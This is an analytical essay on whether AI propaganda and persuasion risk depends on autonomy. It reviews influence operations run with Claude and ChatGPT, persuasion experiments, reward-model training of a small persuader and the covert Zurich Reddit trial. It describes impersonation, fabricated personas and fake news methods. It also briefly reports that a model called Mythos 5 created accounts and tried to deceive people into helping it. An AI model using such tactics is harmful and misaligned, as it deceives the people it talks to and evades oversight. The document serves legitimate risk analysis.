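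Unlike models, people in both countries know which historical grievance will resonate in which region, have accounts and reputations that others trust, and can judge when a message will backfire. Language models also perform much worse in many African languages than in English, so readers could easily recognize a fully automated campaign in Tigrinya or Oromo. But the tools that platforms use to detect manipulation have the same weakness, and a propagandist can compensate for a model's poor language skills by hiring a local speaker.

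This forecast also deserves some caution. The paper is a risk analysis with two illustrative cases, and it doesn't measure the effects of AI propaganda in either country. Its authors chose Mali because they expected the danger to be especially serious there. The argument about language is weaker for campaigns in English, and it will weaken everywhere as models improve. Agents may also soon stop needing people to provide accounts, since Mythos 5 created its own. Local reputation and political judgement seem likely to remain human contributions for longer, because an agent can't gain ten years of standing in a community by writing fluent posts.

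### Cheaper campaigns and campaigns without a human planner

Autonomy can make large influence campaigns possible for groups too small to staff them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one employee can run 20 convincing accounts. A campaign with 10,000 accounts would then need 500 employees. A government with a media army might find them, but a group of five extremists could not. If agents could run the accounts alone, the extremists could run the campaign too, and the government could run it for less money and adapt it faster.

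Autonomy therefore multiplies what operators can do, and those with few people can need it in practice. In cases of misuse, the swarm argument supports the coupling claim only to this extent. A threshold for autonomy could provide warning that many more groups will soon be able to run large campaigns, but not of a well-staffed operator who gets most of the benefit from a model that only writes and translates well.

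An AI with aims of its own can't count on having employees who share them. If it planned alone or deceived people into helping, as Mythos 5 tried to do, it would need a great deal of autonomy to work against a wary target for several months. It might happen to have supporters who act for it without being asked, like the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o. A slant shared by all copies of a model needs no plan, but it would hardly be enough to bring down one particular adviser.

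Propaganda operations in which people chose to use Claude or ChatGPT can therefore refute the coupling claim for misuse. They are much weaker evidence about misalignment, because they began with people who were willing to plan them.

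## Human-run influence operations that used Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies have the best evidence about human-planned operations, because they can read what the operators typed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company found on Claude and shut down. Some belonged to governments or state media, others to advertising and technology firms, and one to an exiled opposition movement. People chose the aims in all nine, so these are cases of misuse. They can show whether a sustained campaign needs an AI with long-horizon autonomy for its planning, adaptation, memory and coordination.

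The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not Anthropic's stronger Fable or Mythos models. They may still have had considerable autonomy available, since recent Opus models can complete software tasks that take a person several hours. Whether a case involved long-horizon autonomy depends on how much of that ability the operators used.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform. Operations the companies rated Category Two typically used several platforms but didn't spread beyond their own accounts, and those rated Category Three usually showed some sign of a real audience. Operations in Category Four got onto the radio or into news outlets, and one in Category Five drew a public response from a politician.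 The scale measures how far material spread, which is weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind. Neither company reports an effect size for any of these operations.

### How people, Claude and ordinary software divided the work

| Operation | People | Claude | Fixed software or files | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Chose countries and political slants | Wrote and rewrote articles | Published them on about 70 sites | Two |
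| Central African radio | Chose topics and talking points, ran the station | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Reused templates and instructions | Four |
| Malaysian election platform | Sold the service, chose targets | Wrote software, news and dossiers | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Russian state media | Chose sources, edited, broadcast | Turned source material into finished copy | None described | Not rated |
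| Iranian institutions | Set the aims, spread the material | Drafted plans, doctrine and content | Operating manuals | Three |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Wrote the scripts, chose the party line | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Requested batches, scheduled videos | Three |
| Iranian opposition's shared agent | Approved content, updated the memory | Wrote posts, profiled people, chatted with them | Long-term memory files | Two |
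| Kenyan political posts | Decided the messages | Turned them into batches of 50 tweets | Reused template | One |
| UAE persona | Set the mission, paid for fake accounts | Wrote reports, testimony and profiles | Doctrine file | Three |

The French operation produced the most text. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, set up about 70 sites that looked like local newsrooms, with invented journalists, and registered their web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Every request to Claude specified the same machine-readable format, an exact length and three or four internal links, so that software could publish the result automatically. Claude sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.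 The agency seems to have had no politics of its own and to have sold influence to customers, though Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. One operator with one set of servers can coordinate 70 websites this way without any agents making plans together.

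A Russian-speaking operative in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created the station in 2017. The operative supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings. Because the operative reused templates and standing instructions, Anthropic concluded that most of the planning came before any prompting. Claude also wrote contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which employees to fire. It refused to name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces. The operative then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

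In Bangladesh, one person automated almost all the daily work of an influence operation. A script named "fake_news_3.py" prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted them to be simple enough for villagers. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred batches. The operator converted the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled YouTube uploads a month or more ahead.

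An operation like this can run for months even though each request to Claude is a short, separate writing job. But a video scheduled a month ahead can't reflect anything that happens in the meantime, and Anthropic describes no step in which viewers' reactions changed the scripts. The definition requires a sustained campaign to adjust to results, so this one barely qualifies as sustained.

The Malaysian platform shows how a model can provide lasting automation by writing code once. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake accounts and kept each one active for a while before use so that it would look genuine. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Once the code was written, ordinary software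 could keep the accounts running. This gives some support to the measurement version of the coupling claim, because a model that does well on the programming tasks in autonomy tests can probably build such a platform. But high scores on those tests would only be a warning that such platforms are cheaper to build, and wouldn't measure how well the messages persuade.

### When Claude also drafted the plans

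Human planning and AI writing are harder to separate in the Iranian operation. Anthropic linked three accounts to state propaganda institutions, one of which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The operators had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals, systems of fake personas, early-warning procedures and timetables for amplifying posts. One set of documents described a nine-part foreign influence programme. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed "a fully staffed program office".

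Claude did some of the planning, but the institutions set the aims and people carried out the plans. The institutions followed an official doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. Dozens of activists in the Mashhad command room repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

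Claude's drafting of plans weakens the coupling claim more than if humans had done all the planning. The claim's defenders can argue that a shortage of competent human planners limits these operations, but drafting a plan on request is a single task, which a model can do without being able to carry the plan out. If Claude's plans were any good, an office with few strategists could run more campaigns without any AI having to pursue a goal for weeks. There is no evidence of how good they were. Anthropic saw the documents being drafted, and a nine-part programme with official branding may have done more to impress a ministry than to influence foreigners.

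### Memory files as a source of continuity

At least four people who work for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran used a shared AI agent named "Viktor", built on Claude, to influence Iranians inside the country and abroad. The council is the political front of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group.

Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory files. Over time, the operators added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. Each new session could begin with the vocabulary and precautions from earlier ones, and the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. The operators did not share account infrastructure or show signs of coordination,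 but Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

People controlled what the operation published. A committee approved content, and correctors passed drafts to managers. The operators often used the phrase "per our contract" and referred to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic thinks the operation was probably centrally directed but could not verify to what extent.

As part of the operation, the operators had the agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also collected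 data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. At one point the impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The operation had much of what a campaign against the finance minister's adviser would need, including a voice the targets trusted, detailed knowledge of each of them and a record of what they had said. The activist had earned that trust over years, and the rest came from stored messages and files. The model did not have to pursue a goal for weeks, but it did more than ghostwrite. It acted with some independence, since it replied to people in live conversation and could work through whole sessions unsupervised. It is not known what the contacts came to believe or did as a result.

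A file also provided continuity across sessions in an operation that Anthropic traced, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One operator maintained a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file repeated the mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", an Islamist movement that the UAE opposes. Claude wrote profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament, dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and reports for a front organisation that had copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, worded to avoid mentioning the UAE. Anthropic's overview lists such testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its case study Anthropic could not confirm that any of it reached the intended audience.

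Deadshot's doctrine file gave every session the same purpose. Operators updated the MEK-aligned files over time with what they had learned about sources, wording and detection. Both supplied memory, but the adaptation in the MEK-aligned case came largely from people editing the files. An agent that rewrites its own memory after each failure might well be different and more dangerous, as a defender of the coupling claim could argue, but an operator with an hour a week to update a file can achieve something similar.

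### Why broadcasters reached more people than fake accounts

Anthropic found that most of the content from its nine cases "drew little or no authentic engagement". The French network is the clearest example, with nearly 9,000 articles and no evidence that they spread beyond its own sites and accounts. AI makes it easy to fill a website, but new sites and accounts start without an audience. In 2024 remarks published by LAist, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo likewise said that AI gives propagandists more volume and better translations but does not solve their main problem, distribution.

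Radio Lengo Songo, by contrast, already had listeners. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried its material, and the operators got some of it onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training scheme for journalists in exchange for airtime. In the Russian state media operation, staff and contractors used Claude as a kind of sub-editor for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, and at least one text went out on air. However, items from state outlets don't always reach a big audience. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

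The ratings don't always match audience size. The MEK-aligned operation could use satellite television and shortwave radio, but Anthropic rated it Category Two because the material stayed within the movement's own media. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi videos Category Three because they appeared on several channels across platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience.

OpenAI's cases from 2026 show a similar pattern. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. According to a headline in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, one campaign, against American data centres, achieved "basically nothing".

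In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The website relied on older methods, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, while related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

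The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, spread much further. The Russian one, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026), operatives posed as education officials and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that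 level.

The operatives in Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, some of which took credit for events the operatives had nothing to do with. They also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, though these were a minority of their requests. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of this material circulated online, and that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operatives also hired researchers in Latin America for a fake research centre, and the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

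The operators of the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the war between the US and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the pieces. One outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked, viewed or answered. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

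### Whether the operations lacked autonomy or an audience

A defender of the coupling claim could cite the low ratings as support. People did the planning and AI did much of the writing, but hardly anyone noticed the operations, so perhaps human planners are a poor substitute for an autonomous AI.

The Iranian articles and comments are the best test of this reply, because the same operators used the same chatbot for both. Nothing in OpenAI's findings suggests that the AI acted more independently when it helped with the articles. The articles reached more people because editors published them to an existing audience. That audience explains the difference in reach much better than autonomy does, although this isn't a controlled experiment, since long articles differ from short comments in other ways too.

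The other cases fit this pattern. The French and Bangladeshi operators automated their work most thoroughly, and neither found much of an audience. Dark Clark, which had the widest reach, relied on emails to schools, paid researchers and journalists looking for a story. This comparison is weaker because an operator's wealth probably affects both how much it automates and how many people it reaches. A state that owns a radio station has staff and little need to automate, while one person in rural Bangladesh without a station has good reason to write a script. Automation may therefore have helped the poorer operators even though they reached fewer people than the state did.

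Autonomy might also help operators build an audience, as in the swarm scenario, but none of these operations tried to win over online communities that way at scale. If this worked, operators without a broadcaster could slowly gain an audience like the one the Russian operative in Bangui already had, without buying a station or deceiving an editor.

Production and distribution also overlap somewhat. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranian operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. Better prose got the operators past editors and so gave them access to the outlets' readers. A model that only writes well can therefore solve part of the distribution problem, at least where gatekeepers judge strangers by their writing.

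Dark Clark is less useful as evidence than its rating suggests. It shows that people can run a far-reaching operation without an autonomous AI, but Russian agencies had already shown this long before ChatGPT. An operation counts against the coupling claim only if the danger comes from the AI, and here the AI mostly did office work. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Iranian articles are better evidence of what AI added, and the MEK-aligned network's shared agent is better still, though neither case includes a measurement of changed beliefs.

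Reach is also a poor measure of harm when an operation has few targets. A campaign to turn a finance minister against an adviser might involve five people and would rank low on the Breakout Scale. The MEK-aligned agent's conversations with people in Iran are similar, because a person there could be arrested over a private chat that never reaches a wider audience.

Anthropic's surveillance cases include another targeted effort, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese government. An operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the approach was convincing. The effort lasted several days and included offers of money. The human operator directed it throughout and lacked only the language, which Claude could supply one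 message at a time.

Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" in its discussion of cyberattacks, where AI agents worked far more independently than in the influence cases. Autonomy increases speed and scale, but severity depends on many other things. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Hacking differs from persuasion, and its damage is much easier to measure. Still, the case that autonomy matters to harm should be strongest for cyberattacks, and even there the worst damage did not depend on it.

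### What the companies could not see

All of these operations got caught, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample. They probably make AI propaganda look more sophisticated than it normally is, but they may also understate its potential reach, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The Kenyan posts were found after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African operation after a tip from investigators who track Wagner. Operators who leave fewer traces, or who run a downloadable model on their own computers, may never appear in such a report.

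Anthropic also cannot directly see what happens to the material once it leaves Claude. It then relies on public sources, data from other companies and sometimes the operators' own figures, which can be inflated. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. The companies see only the production stage well, so their evidence is much stronger on who planned the operations and what supplied the memory than on whether anyone was persuaded.

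These cases support OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release. In one month's report, operations using the same company's chatbot ranged from Category Two to Category Five, depending on who used it and whose audience they reached. Testing the model alone, for autonomy or persuasion, could not have predicted that range.

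## AI against expert human persuaders in single conversations

Experiments can measure whether an AI changed anyone's mind, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not see in their propaganda cases. When researchers set the goal and the chat lasts about ten minutes, the AI's persuasive power can't come from long-horizon autonomy.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

The hardest test of this kind comes from the University of Oxford and AISI. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments in which AI systems and expert humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They registered each design before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

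In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The six AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to argue with facts and evidence.

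The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They ran a three-week persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The third group was 19 professional canvassers, hired at £140 an hour, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, and the next three won smaller prizes. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, which was larger the closer their results came to the AI's.

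| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. Its lead over the coached debaters comes only from the experiment that included them, where the AI's effect was slightly larger. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and the AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was widest among people who were initially less sympathetic to the proposal.

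Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. The 43 who came back spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

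Campaign ads are easier to outperform than expert human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how much chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition. The average increase was 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. But the video lasted under a minute, so the chatbots had far more time with each person.

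### Why the AI won

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly human speed and length, with about 55 words per message and a 92-second wait. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

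The extra words seem to have made the AI more persuasive because they carried more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. With the number of claims controlled for, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

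The evidence on speed and length is stronger than the evidence on claims, because the researchers set the speed and length but only counted the claims. Long, instant replies may also leave people less chance to think of objections. Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, that instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points and made little difference to three other models.

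Either explanation counts against the coupling claim. Language models could write quickly and recall facts on almost any subject long before they could work alone for hours, so the AI's advantage over the debaters has little to do with autonomy.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured real donations, because people can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

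Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that a result about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. That seems right, since giving away 60 pence of an unexpected bonus is hardly a financial decision, and canvassers normally ask for much more, often face to face. Linch guesses that AI's broader persuasive ability, including relationship-building and mass persuasion, is between that of an average person and an average professional.

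In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and instructed the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. People counted as having signed only if they completed the form on a separate website, which required a name and an email address.

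These experiments also complicate the information-based explanation. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). With only 15 and 8 data points, however, these correlations can't rule out a moderate link. It is more believable that the two effects are separate because attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it.

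A model that rarely changes anyone's mind could still be good at getting sympathisers to act, and a test that measures only opinions would miss this. One of the more effective strategies, at 20.6 points, led people through increasing commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge. This is a kind of planning, since each step prepares for the next, but the whole plan takes only a few minutes.

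### Training a small model to persuade

The most direct evidence against the coupling claim comes from an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that these came from more than 42,000 people.

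In the study, a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point, surprisingly little given how much people worry about microtargeting. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart, apparently the same size but with different post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the study's estimate, even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add less than that.

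Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to train models for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

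The study did not measure autonomy, so its relevance to the coupling claim has to be inferred, but the inference is fairly safe. A model as small as Llama-3.1-8B would make almost no progress on a week-long software project. The procedure that made it persuasive only taught the system to choose the next message, so it would score very badly on an autonomy test both before and after. A model can therefore be as persuasive as a leading model of its day without long-horizon autonomy.

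The reward model, however, was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system would not have fitted on a laptop. A propagandist who wanted to copy the method would also need thousands of conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. The cost and the data are real obstacles, but an autonomy test would not detect anyone overcoming them.

Some evidence supports the measurement version of the claim. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers kept post-training the same, and Chen and colleagues attribute the success of recent chatbots against campaign advertisements to gains in general ability. Autonomy and persuasion may well rise together on average, but that offers little reassurance if someone can train a weak model specifically to persuade.

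### The cost in accuracy

More persuasive models were often less accurate. Across the *Science* study, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to rely on information, and 78% under other instructions. The combination of model, training and prompt that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1, but 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

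The falsehoods were probably a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may eventually run out of reliable ones. Listeners are a weak safeguard, since participants in the contests with debaters were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

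Accuracy matters more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, but they became much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of harm by requiring its models to be truthful, but someone running their own copy of a small model would not have to keep that requirement.

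### How long the effects last and who would listen

Most of the change in attitude fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contests with human experts again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies five to ten months after their chats. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

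The coupling claim still has a reasonable defence. If severe harm requires people to hold a new belief for years, one conversation is far from enough, and something has to sustain the influence. But some decisions take only a moment and are hard to undo. Someone who transfers their savings to a fraudster or casts a vote the day after a chat has acted before the effect could fade. Like DeepMind's study, these experiments did not test such decisions, and their requests were only for a signature or some pence.

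Participants were also unusually attentive. The researchers paid them to take part, they had agreed to hold a conversation, and many came back for several sessions. Outside a study, people can close the chat window. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Distrust can also weaken the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people had first read that it was biased against their party.

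The human experts were also at a disadvantage because they were typing to strangers. The finance minister's adviser of ten years would have a record the minister can check and a relationship that no ten-minute chat can match. It is unclear whether an AI can build such influence by raising a subject repeatedly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while two months of covert persuasion barely moved them.

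## The covert Reddit trial and the arithmetic of many separate conversations

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where members post an opinion and others argue against it. Members give a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

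The trial is close to a pure case of influence spread over separate conversations. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the archive the forum's moderators later released contains 1,532 AI comments in 1,515 threads. The accounts hardly ever returned to a thread, so they had no relationship with anyone and no earlier exchanges to remember.

### What the Zurich team set up

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned summary, describes the procedure. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each one at random to one of three conditions:

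- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalisation condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The persuading models received these guesses.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

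The models drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online 10 minutes to three hours later. A researcher read every comment before it went online to check that it was harmless. The models were a specially trained GPT-4o and ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, and they could do little extended work alone.

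Many of the comments made false claims about who wrote them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the whole archive and checked samples of the labels. About 43% of comments claimed a personal identity, 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no model has, and 75% cited outside sources. Most human replies on the forum include no claim to authority.

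### How often the comments won

Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, community-aligned ones 9% and human replies 2.7%. The human average includes many lazy replies, but the personalised comments also had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. Using guesses about each poster's background to personalise comments made almost no difference. Tailoring had a similarly small effect in the larger laboratory experiments.

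These rates are probably too high. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the team dropped the 583 that were later deleted. If stubborn posters' threads are more likely to be deleted, the remaining 478 came from people who were easier to persuade. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of press coverage, quotes the team's total of 137 deltas. Over the 1,532 archived comments, that is about 9%, half the headline rate but still roughly three times the human one. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the team did not control for trolls or other bots, so some of the AI comments may have persuaded other AI accounts. Outsiders can't settle much of this because the public archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

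The forum is also an unusually favourable setting for persuasion. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) describes it as a place where people post opinions they accept may be wrong. Posters ask for counterarguments and read the replies, and custom encourages them to say publicly when a reply makes them reconsider. A delta can also mark a small concession on a minor subject, such as the quality of Costco's chicken, and nobody checked whether posters still held their new views a week later.

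The trial also differed from propaganda, which pushes people toward one position. The forum's rules require a direct reply to challenge the post, so the accounts argued against whatever each person believed. They would argue against a policy to a supporter and for it to an opponent, so even a thousand deltas need not move public opinion in either direction.

### The ethical objections and the unpublished paper

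The team told the moderators about the trial only after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that people on the forum "ask for arguments against views they hold", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the trial "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

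The objections went beyond the missing consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the profiling prompt falsely stated that the users had agreed to donate their data. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Alpert and Adams, the team also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without seeking approval. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that the risks were minimal and the findings worth publishing. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

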